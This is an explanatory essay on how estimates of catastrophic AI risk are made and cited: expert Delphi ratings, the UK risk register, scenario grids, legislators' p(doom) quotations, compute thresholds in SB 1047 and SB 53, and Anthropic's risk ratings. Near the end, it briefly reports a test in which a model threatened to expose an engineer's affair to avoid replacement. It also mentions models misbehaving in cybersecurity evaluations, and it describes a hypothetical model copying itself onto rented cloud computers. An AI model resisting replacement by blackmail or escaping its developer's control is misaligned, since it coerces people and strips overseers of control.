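The organisers recruited experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three. The 24 risks came from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

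The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that existing practices continue unchanged (business as usual) and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it. The table gives results for the five risks with the highest average severity and for AI misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals or values).

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, existing practices | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
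|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |

Misalignment misses the top five on average severity, although the experts gave it a higher chance of being catastrophic than they gave false information. An official who ranks the risks by their chance of catastrophe would therefore get a different top five. This can happen because an average treats the five levels as equally spaced. A risk that is certain to be "substantial" (1 to 99 in terms of deaths) scores 3. A risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic also scores 3, although it has a 50% chance of killing more than a million people.

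The levels are very wide. "Severe" runs from about 100 deaths, where "substantial" ends, to a million. The financial scale has a gap between severe losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. The organisers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They also acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. Permanent authoritarian rule is classed as catastrophic, as are a million deaths, but its harm might be closer to that of a hundred million deaths.

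The study didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe across all the risks, and the individual estimates aren't enough to calculate it. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. The study's organisers warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some of the categories also overlap. A bioweapon made with AI's help, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

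The organisers list other reasons for caution. Their experts are specialists in AI risk without a forecasting record, and some nominated themselves, so they may be more worried than other experts. Forecasting tournaments produced far lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much larger catastrophe of around 800 million deaths. The organisers describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The count of 18 is therefore less firm than the finding that these experts expected pragmatic efforts to reduce every risk. The size of that reduction is also hard to interpret, because the organisers didn't define "pragmatic" and the experts may have imagined different policies.

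### AI in the UK's risk register

The United Kingdom's published register of national emergencies contains 95 risks, but its matrix has only 25 cells, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, and impact runs from minor to catastrophic. Officials rate the "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. A future pandemic is in the 5–25% band with a catastrophic impact.

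Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, so the standard scales don't let readers compare different threats as accurately as the guide suggests. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years goes in the 1–5% band. At the same yearly rate, its chance over five years would be nearly 10%, which falls in the 5–25% band. A reader who compares it with a flood in that higher band will think the flood more likely, when the two could be equally likely over five years.

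In the Delphi study, experts gave all 24 AI risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and none a chance above 25%. If the register used those figures and the study's definition of catastrophe, all 24 would fall in the same cell as the pandemic, and an official could not use the matrix to decide which of them to deal with first.

AI has no cell of its own in the matrix because the government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The matrix covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. AI still affects the matrix indirectly, because the officials responsible for each acute risk have to show how chronic risks could make it worse. Cyberattacks are the guide's main example.

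The UK Government assesses chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025. It describes probabilistic methods as "less effective" for systemic, long-lasting risks. Its entry on AI describes the current evidence, examples of vulnerabilities and possible developments, including job losses, disinformation and an arms race, but gives no score for likelihood or impact. This avoids false precision, but readers cannot compare AI with pandemics or floods on the same scale.

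Classifying AI as a chronic risk suits the gradual loss of jobs better than a sudden emergency. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, did include loss of control. The next register, published five months later, still treats AI as a chronic risk.

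Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, criticise this arrangement for excluding the hard-to-anticipate emergencies that AI could cause. They also point out that a high rank doesn't guarantee good preparation. An influenza pandemic topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020, but officials planned for too specific a kind of pandemic and did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

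### How analysts build a scenario grid

Scenario grids are a way of preparing for several possible futures. Analysts choose a few major uncertainties that nobody can settle in advance, pick opposite extremes for each, and combine them. For example, two questions, whether AI progress is fast or slow and whether few or many companies control the best models, give four possible futures. The analysts then write a story about how each future comes about and what it is like to live in.

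The number of combinations grows quickly as questions are added, so analysts usually keep only some of them. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written by the Government Office for Science for British policymakers, starts from six critical uncertainties. Two extremes for each would allow 64 combinations, but the report has five scenarios: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The summary describes them as "plausible and stretching" and gives none of them a probability. Choosing which combinations to keep takes judgement. The think tank CFG, which calls its scenarios for advanced AI "not predictive", says it combined structured methods with expert judgement and rules of thumb suited to the task.

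Official scenarios can also vary a single uncertain factor. The OECD scenarios in the 2026 International AI Safety Report differ in how fast AI progresses up to 2030, from stalling to accelerating.

If a scenario grid's dividing lines are clear, every possible future belongs in one of its boxes. But each box contains countless futures, and the analysts write only one story for it, usually near an extreme. Futures near the middle of the grid may resemble none of the stories. The grid also leaves out any uncertainty the analysts didn't choose. For example, a grid based on the speed of progress and the number of companies has no separate box for a future in which public opposition stops the building of data centres.

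Boxes of equal size can also suggest that the scenarios are equally likely. If fast progress has an 80% chance and control by a few companies has a 70% chance, and the two are independent, the four boxes have probabilities of 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%. Leaving the numbers out prevents false precision, but it hides that the future with both is more than nine times as likely as the future with neither. "Plausible" is a vague judgement about likelihood, since it could describe either future.

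### Why details make a story more convincing and less likely

Stories need details, but each uncertain detail added makes the whole story less probable, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Suppose an official sees a 60% chance that AI will do most programming by 2030, a 20% chance that attackers will use it to black out a large city if it does, and a 30% chance that governments will respond with a treaty if that blackout happens. The whole story has a probability of 3.6%, even though each event helps to explain the next.

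People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of its parts, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters for it. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario included the first group's event and so could not be more likely.

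The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations. Someone who hadn't thought of that reason could sensibly raise their estimate, but their estimate for a break from any cause would have to be at least as high as their estimate for an invasion followed by a break. Similarly, a scenario may reveal a route to disaster that an official had overlooked, and so justify more concern about disasters of that general kind, but it doesn't justify expecting the particular sequence of events it describes.

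This error is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people multiply estimates for separate steps and get too low an overall probability. People who read the same steps as a story don't multiply anything, and may overestimate the overall probability because the steps fit together so well.

### Using scenarios to test plans

People who write scenarios usually reply that they aren't making predictions. The Government Office for Science wants policymakers to use its five futures to test their assumptions and develop policies that would work in all of them. Someone testing a plan can learn from a scenario without believing it will happen, just as a fire drill can reveal a locked exit in a building that never burns down.

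Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down. If no agency has those powers, the plan has a gap whether the chance of the event is 1% or 20%.

Mengesha and colleagues sort possible crises into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They divide each class using three either-or questions, such as whether the harm was intended, and fill the eight resulting combinations with scenarios. They then rate how much each government capability would help in each scenario. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But they rated mobilising institutions as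 decisive in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting the deployment of AI systems. They treat these rankings as illustrative because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

The method doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, but counting them weights them equally. Suppose one measure would help in six of eight scenarios and another only in the remaining two. The first looks better, but if those two scenarios have a combined probability of 80%, the second is more likely to be needed. The choice of scenarios also affects the count. When scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, Mengesha and colleagues kept the more severe one. They also note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat.

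Probabilities matter much less when the same measure helps in nearly every scenario. If a government can afford only one of two measures that help in different scenarios, a scenario grid can show officials that they face this choice, but to make it they also need some view of how likely each scenario is.

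## What happens to these estimates when legislators cite them?

Legislators usually see an estimate in a briefing or a speech, without the questionnaire or model that produced it. Parliaments publish what their members say, and committees publish the analyses they use, so anyone can compare a cited figure with the original.

### "Half of AI researchers"

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) announced the first results of that year's survey, starting with a 50% chance that within 37 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A different result, from one of the extinction questions, became famous. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) traced how it spread. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made it the main argument of a popular talk, and the physicist Max Tegmark repeated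 it in *Time*. By January 2026, a version of it had reached the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament.

| Where the claim appeared | Who gave at least a 10% chance | What they gave it to |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2022 | 81 of 162 respondents | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Harris's website | Half of AI researchers | Inability to control AI causes extinction |
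| Tegmark in *Time* | Half of AI researchers | AI causes extinction |
| Lord Strasburger, House of Lords, 2026 | A majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey | Superintelligent AI causes an outcome as bad as extinction |

Harris and Tegmark both left out disempowerment, so respondents who feared only that people would permanently lose power were counted as predicting human extinction. A *Scientific American* article that criticised the surveys gave the full definition in one sentence. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, although the 149 people whose question didn't mention it gave a median of only 5%. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the *New York Times* that over 700 academics had answered the question, but that is roughly the number who took part in the whole survey.

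The phrase "at least" will also lead most listeners to hear "half give at least 10%" as a minimum, although 10% was the middle of the answers. If 81 of 162 people answered 10% or more, the other 81 answered less, and a speaker could have reported that half just as accurately.

Sundin's main objection is that only 4% of the people invited to the survey answered this question. This matters less than it seems to, because most participants were never shown the question. With 162 answers, sampling error alone means the share among all participants could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%. The share was almost the same in 2023, so "half" was a fair summary of the answers to this wording. Sundin's stronger objection is that the speakers picked the version with the higher median. The survey could also support an optimistic headline. Of the 559 people who divided 100% among five long-run outcomes,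 20% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 9% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance.

Lord Strasburger spoke on 29 January 2026 in a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (transcript republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). He included the idea of an outcome "as bad as human extinction", which Harris and Tegmark had omitted, but reported exactly half as a majority. He used the 2022 result although the 2023 survey had about four times as many answers to the question. Strasburger also said that reviews of expert opinion, none of which he named, suggest a probability of 5% to 20%, and argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation.

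Half an hour later the Conservative Lord Markham said that "very serious and knowledgeable people" talk about "risks of 10% or so". He left out the survey the figure came from and the event it referred to. Markham agreed that 10% was significant but opposed a one-sided moratorium, because he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first. Strasburger wanted a moratorium because of much the same number. A better estimate of the risk would not have settled their disagreement about whether anyone could enforce a moratorium.

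### How wording changes from one speaker to the next

Individual experts' estimates change in similar ways. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax said that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25% (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Amodei told the outlet in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which would include extinction but might also include a lasting dictatorship. Fairfax gave no source, and the lower end of his range may come from a different interview.

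A legislator can also choose among several estimates by the same person. In a House of Commons debate in December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed quoted the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as putting the existential threat at "more than 50%" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Axios gives Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction as 10% to 20%. Mohamed did not mention the lower figure, so members who heard only the debate could not have known about it.

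Hedges disappear quickly when legislators repeat an estimate. In the 8 January debate, Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei as saying that "maybe" people understand 3% of how AI systems work. Three weeks later, Lord Clement-Jones told the House that Amodei "admits that we understand only 3%". Nobody has a scale for measuring understanding of an AI system, so Amodei's 3% can only have meant "very little", but without the "maybe" it sounds like a measurement.

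On 3 February, a speaker in Parliament restated a minister's estimate without its hedge. Baroness Berger had asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong warned that there was considerable debate, then said "some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The next speaker thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" over the next couple of years, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. The minister had not given a date that close, though some forecasters moved theirs that close later in 2026.

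Campaigners help to prepare many of these speeches. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, as did Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster in the moratorium debate. Mohamed thanked members of PauseAI and urged colleagues to read its briefing. More than 100 British parliamentarians supported ControlAI's campaign in January 2026, and more than 125 did by July, when Fortune (2026) reported on it. Shared briefings could explain why speakers repeat the same quotations, though no speaker said where a particular figure came from.

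### The evidence behind SB 1047

In early 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for dangerous abilities and keep the means to shut them down. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office cited "one recent survey" in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority and 73% expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The office didn't name the survey, but the figures appear to come from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

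Wiener's office was right to cite two questions about attitudes from that survey rather than its median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A survey can directly measure whether researchers want more work on safety, but their estimates of extinction are useful only if they know something about its probability. The 70% could still be too high if the researchers who declined to take part were less likely to want that work, and a reader who doesn't know which survey it was can't check.

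Committee staff write an analysis of a bill for members before a hearing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) supports its concern about extreme risks mainly with open letters, including the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority and the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. When the industry group Chamber of Progress dismissed the threats as "speculative fiction", staff responded by citing public statements from industry leaders and academics, and quoted Hinton and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in support of the bill.

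In that exchange the staff showed who was worried but not how worried they were. Someone could sign the Center for AI Safety's statement whether they thought the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%. The statement therefore can't mislead anyone with false precision, but a legislator can't use it to weigh the danger against the cost of the bill. It was good evidence against the narrower charge that the threat was imaginary, since the signatories included the heads of the main AI companies.

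### What a compute threshold measures

The most influential number in SB 1047 was 10^26 FLOP, the amount of training computation above which the bill's duties applied. Bio Anchors uses the same unit to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, whereas a legislator setting a threshold only has to decide which models are worth checking.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes Wiener's explanation of the state's threshold, which relies on test results and training computation rather than a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 FLOP. Tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous abilities, and a model's average performance rises predictably with training computation. Wiener concluded that nobody could rule out hazardous abilities in models ten times larger without testing them. President Biden's executive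 order of October 2023 had already set 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for its reporting requirements. The European Union chose 10^25, which was about the level of the largest models at the time and a tenth of California's threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Other conditions | How the scope can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Regulators can also consider other measures, such as the number of users | A scientific panel can flag models below the threshold |
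| SB 1047, April 2024 | 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | None | Better algorithms bring smaller models within scope |
| SB 1047 with the amendments proposed in June 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | Training must also cost over $100 million | A state agency could change the FLOP figure from 2027, but not the cost |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A state department recommends changes to the legislature each year |

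Computation has practical advantages as a measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A high threshold also exempts almost every start-up and university without anyone having to examine their models.

The main weakness is that the threshold stays fixed while the technology changes. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce predicted that it would be obsolete within a year. The coalition also called the definition both too broad and too narrow, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. Both problems grow over time under the rates that Crox used to correct Bio Anchors. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 1.8 years, and the rules written for exceptional models then cover ordinary leading ones. If better algorithms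 make computation three times as effective each year, then after 2.1 years a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match what 10^26 would have achieved at the start. That model would escape the rules despite being as capable as the models that worried legislators.

The April version of the bill dealt with the second error by also covering any model with performance similar to that of a 10^26 model from 2024. The committee's staff asked who would choose the benchmarks. By June, legislators had removed that clause and added the $100 million condition, which meant the bill's scope would shrink as computing became cheaper. Suppose 10^26 FLOP cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and the price halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. By 2029, $100 million would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and any model trained with less would be exempt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's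 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) acknowledges that the legislature might have to amend the cost condition for this reason.

The Assembly committee's staff also examined the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model would become responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to leaked specifications posted on Twitter, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many, could begin to change a model's behaviour. The bill's fine-tuning threshold, by contrast, was almost a third of the computation for a whole new model, so the original developer could have remained responsible for a model that somebody else had altered considerably.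 The staff admitted that the leak might be unreliable, but it was good enough for this argument because their conclusion would hold even if the leaked figure were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

In the same analysis, the committee's staff read more into the main threshold than Wiener had. The bill let developers avoid most duties if they could give reasonable assurance that their model had no hazardous abilities. The staff proposed abolishing this exemption, partly because developers had to make the judgement before training the model. They also argued that the bill was "predicated on the notion" that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so exempting some of them made little sense. Wiener had claimed only that nobody could know whether such models were safe without testing them. A page earlier, the staff had written that models trained with 10^26 operations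 might turn out to be completely harmless.

A law needs an exact threshold, like a speed limit, so that developers know whether it applies to them. The exactness does no harm until someone treats the threshold as the point where danger begins. In this case, that mistake would have had a modest practical effect, since the amendment mostly meant that more developers would have to assess their models. A governor or a court that made the opposite inference, that models below 10^26 are safe, could do more damage.

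When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A working group he then appointed agreed that a single threshold was inadequate and recommended that legislators be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its value. SB 53, the narrower bill Newsom signed in September 2025, still kept 10^26 FLOP in its definition of a frontier model. Keeping the threshold is easier to understand if it works only as a first filter, and SB 53 mostly requires the developers it covers to publish information and report incidents.

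### Figures against the bill

Opponents of SB 1047 also used numbers. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study posted on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, concludes that "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries will close or leave because of the bill. It calls the potential loss difficult to quantify and does not estimate how many companies would close or leave. Most of its figures describe the industry's size.

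The study reports that one AI-related industry employed 111,259 people in California in 2023 and generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax. That industry category covers research and development in engineering and the physical and life sciences, apart from nanotechnology and biotechnology, so it includes many laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. Even if every job were in AI, the loss would depend on the share that left. Losing 1% of the tax would cost the state about $19 million a year, and losing half would cost it $930 million. The study has no evidence for either share.

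The study also calls a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion a 32% increase, when it is 132%. The mistake weakens the industry's case, so it looks like carelessness rather than exaggeration. The June text counted only computing power, valued at the average market price, towards the $100 million condition, yet the consultants suggest that start-ups can't know whether researchers' salaries or the purchase of data would count.

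Predictions of exodus and extinction have the same weakness here, because in both cases the speaker puts real numbers next to a conclusion that depends on a different, unmeasured quantity. Encina's study is dated 12 August 2024, after both committee hearings, so it can't have influenced the committees' analyses. A committee later quoted a long extract from Newsom's veto message. In that extract, he objects to the bill's focus on large models and its lack of an "empirical trajectory analysis", but gives no estimate of jobs or taxes lost.

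### *AI 2027* in a footnote

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, mentions a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. It says the race to build AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks might be close to its end. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September 2024 that such AI could be "a few thousand days" away. It adds that Amodei thought it might come sooner, with a footnote that also cites *AI 2027*.

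The footnote gives the scenario's title and publication date. A reader who stops there will probably take 2027 as its authors' central forecast, as many readers of the scenario did. The text adds that some experts doubt such AI is imminent or attainable. The misunderstanding would matter little for this bill, because its duties begin when a company trains a large enough model, whatever the year. It would matter much more in a debate over how many years a government has to retrain workers.

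The same analysis has better-supported figures on computing power. The staff cited a projection from the International AI Safety Report that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much training computation as in 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. The 2030 figure implies growth of about 3.7 times a year, very close to the measured rate for 2020 to 2025. The projection starts from a measured trend, though past growth doesn't guarantee that developers can keep paying for more computation until 2030.

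Legislators and forecasters also use the word "catastrophic" for very different events. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The experts in the Delphi study estimated the probability of outcomes such as a million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2% and 10% were probabilities that a tenth of humanity would die. A legislator who cited any of these figures as the probability of a catastrophe as the law defines it would greatly understate that probability.

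The institute's question about whether AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 is a closer match. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this more likely than not. The match is imperfect because the law requires a single incident in which a model does something specific, such as giving expert help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. But a forecast of this outcome, which even the sceptics consider likely, is more relevant to a law with this definition than anyone's p(doom).

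### Numbers and named experts

Legislators cite probabilities of catastrophe in these debates less often than press coverage might suggest. Eleven people spoke on the substance of the moratorium in January 2026, and only Strasburger and Markham gave a probability. Hunt, who opened the debate, relied on Amodei's warning about "almost unimaginable power" and on a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Foster cited a cyberattack in which Anthropic's model had carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks. Several speakers mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if everyone else did. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, gave no probability and pointed out that the institute had tested more than 30 models.

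The debate on 8 January began with a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might escape human control. In another exchange, on Westminster Brief, a peer argued that AI developers "have repeatedly requested tighter controls". California's committee staff likewise gave more space to open letters and tests in which models misbehaved than to any forecast. In one test they described for SB 53, an Anthropic model responded to news of its replacement by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair.

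Counting mentions suggests that legislators often use numbers to support concerns they already have for other reasons. But it can't show what persuaded anybody, and a single memorable percentage may have more effect than ten quotations. Incidents can also lose detail when people retell them. Mohamed told the Commons that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week were "being affected" by mental health emergencies. He had multiplied 800 million users by 0.07%, OpenAI's figure for the share who showed signs of such an emergency.

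Probabilities became more prominent in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios reported that figure alongside Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction and Amodei's 25% for things going very badly, although only Hubinger's had a ten-year limit. Axios also explained that inside an AI company 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", while outsiders hear it as they would the chance of a plane crash. By then Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was inviting fellow senators to a briefing on AI's dangers.

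In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones responded to the same warnings by calling for an international treaty. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes his letter, which said opinions ranged from the end of humanity to marketing hype. Jones did not choose a figure between the two, but wrote, "Either way, governments must now step in."

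## How do AI companies and funders use such estimates in their own decisions?

AI companies know more than legislators about their newest models, because they can test them before anyone outside the company uses them. But a test score doesn't show how dangerous a model would be in the world. Someone there has to judge that, and usually reports the judgement as a level or a phrase such as "very low".

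### From test results to a rating

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It explained the procedure in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Staff run automated tests, ask outside experts to probe the model, and hold trials to see how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Specialists write up the findings and colleagues comment on them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision.

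Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy based particular safeguards mainly on whether a model had crossed a threshold of ability. The third version kept thresholds but put more weight on an overall assessment of risk. Porter found that professions under outside suspicion tend to replace discretion with rules. Anthropic instead moved some way towards discretion, although it also began publishing regular risk reports that outsiders can criticise.

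OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels". Those terms describe what a model could do, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards. A model could therefore be Critical for its hacking abilities and still pose a low risk if very few people can use it.

Anthropic uses both measurement and judgement in its ratings for biological weapons. One threshold covers models that could significantly help a team that includes experts make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In one trial, Anthropic asked people with biology PhDs to construct catastrophic scenarios. All their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas leading experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded, partly from this trial, that the model had not crossed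 the threshold.

Another team could repeat the trial to check the result, but the rating also depends on how Anthropic interprets "significant help". The company acknowledges that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already give such teams significant help, simply by making them more productive. It decided that the threshold was not meant to cover this, and expects to reword the policy. The decision seems reasonable, but it shows that the same test results can lead to different ratings depending on how a company interprets a phrase.

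A lower threshold covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether its model had crossed this threshold, so it applied the safeguards as if it had, including filters that block dangerous answers as the model produces them. The company then judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". An uncertain estimate does little harm when the precaution is easy enough to take anyway, but it matters more when the only adequate precaution would be to keep the model off the market.

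### When the tests run out

Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits. The company had to rely more on trends in performance, which it calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", and on reports from its staff, which it calls "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

Anthropic used both kinds of evidence to judge whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it can replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of top researchers. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analyst places the start of the faster period. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research rather than help from AI. It concluded, with less confidence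 than for earlier models, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

The acceleration was measured, though loosely, but the rating depended on its cause, which nobody had measured. In October, METR looked at a period that included the spring and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The two judgements don't strictly conflict, since Anthropic had better models by October, but they show how much can depend on an explanation that neither organisation could test directly.

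The staff reports included a survey in which Anthropic's researchers estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a 40-fold gain. Forecasters later considered the same average as an input for their uplift model. It was a geometric mean, so it would also be four if half the staff had answered two and the other half eight.

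Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, but this survey didn't have to be very accurate because its average was far below the threshold of 40. If the staff had underestimated the gain by a factor of three, the true figure would still have been only 12. The same survey would be nearly useless if its average were 30. The conclusion also depends on the threshold, since a threefold underestimate would have changed the result if the threshold had been 10.

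Anthropic also tests how well a model can substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the company's August 2026 report, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Such scores let the company compare models more consistently than a survey does, but someone still has to judge whether the 12.5-point rise from Mythos 5 to the unreleased model brings it close to replacing a research team.

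### What "low" means

Anthropic's alignment ratings cover the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called it very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A risk can keep rising under the same description. If it doubled with each of five successive models, it would end up 32 times as high and might still seem "very low".

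In June 2026, the summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 described alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed section. In the card for the next versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty after models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

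The difference between the two phrases was therefore a mistake in June, but two months later it reflected a reassessment. A numerical scale would have shown readers how much the reassessment mattered, but Anthropic's explanation of its ratings in the April card gives no probability for either phrase. One reader could take "very low" to mean one in a hundred, and another could take it to mean one in a million. The UK's risk register also uses bands, but it publishes their numerical limits.

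Anthropic has a reason to avoid numbers, since it would struggle to defend choosing 0.3% rather than 0.6%. But the phrase doesn't show whether the rating changed because the incidents made a catastrophe seem more likely or because they left the company less able to rule one out. Lohn's separate figures for Belief and Plausibility would distinguish the two.

The event being estimated can also vary. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, catastrophic risk means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For legal compliance, the company uses a much broader definition, close to SB 53's, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths. The risk could therefore be low under the policy's definition but considerable under the legal one.

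Anthropic acknowledges in the April card that its judgements of what models can do depend increasingly on subjective impressions, and that it found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model. But Anthropic also profits from the models it judges. It redacted parts of the Mythos Preview risk report and gave the full text to an internal stress-testing team.

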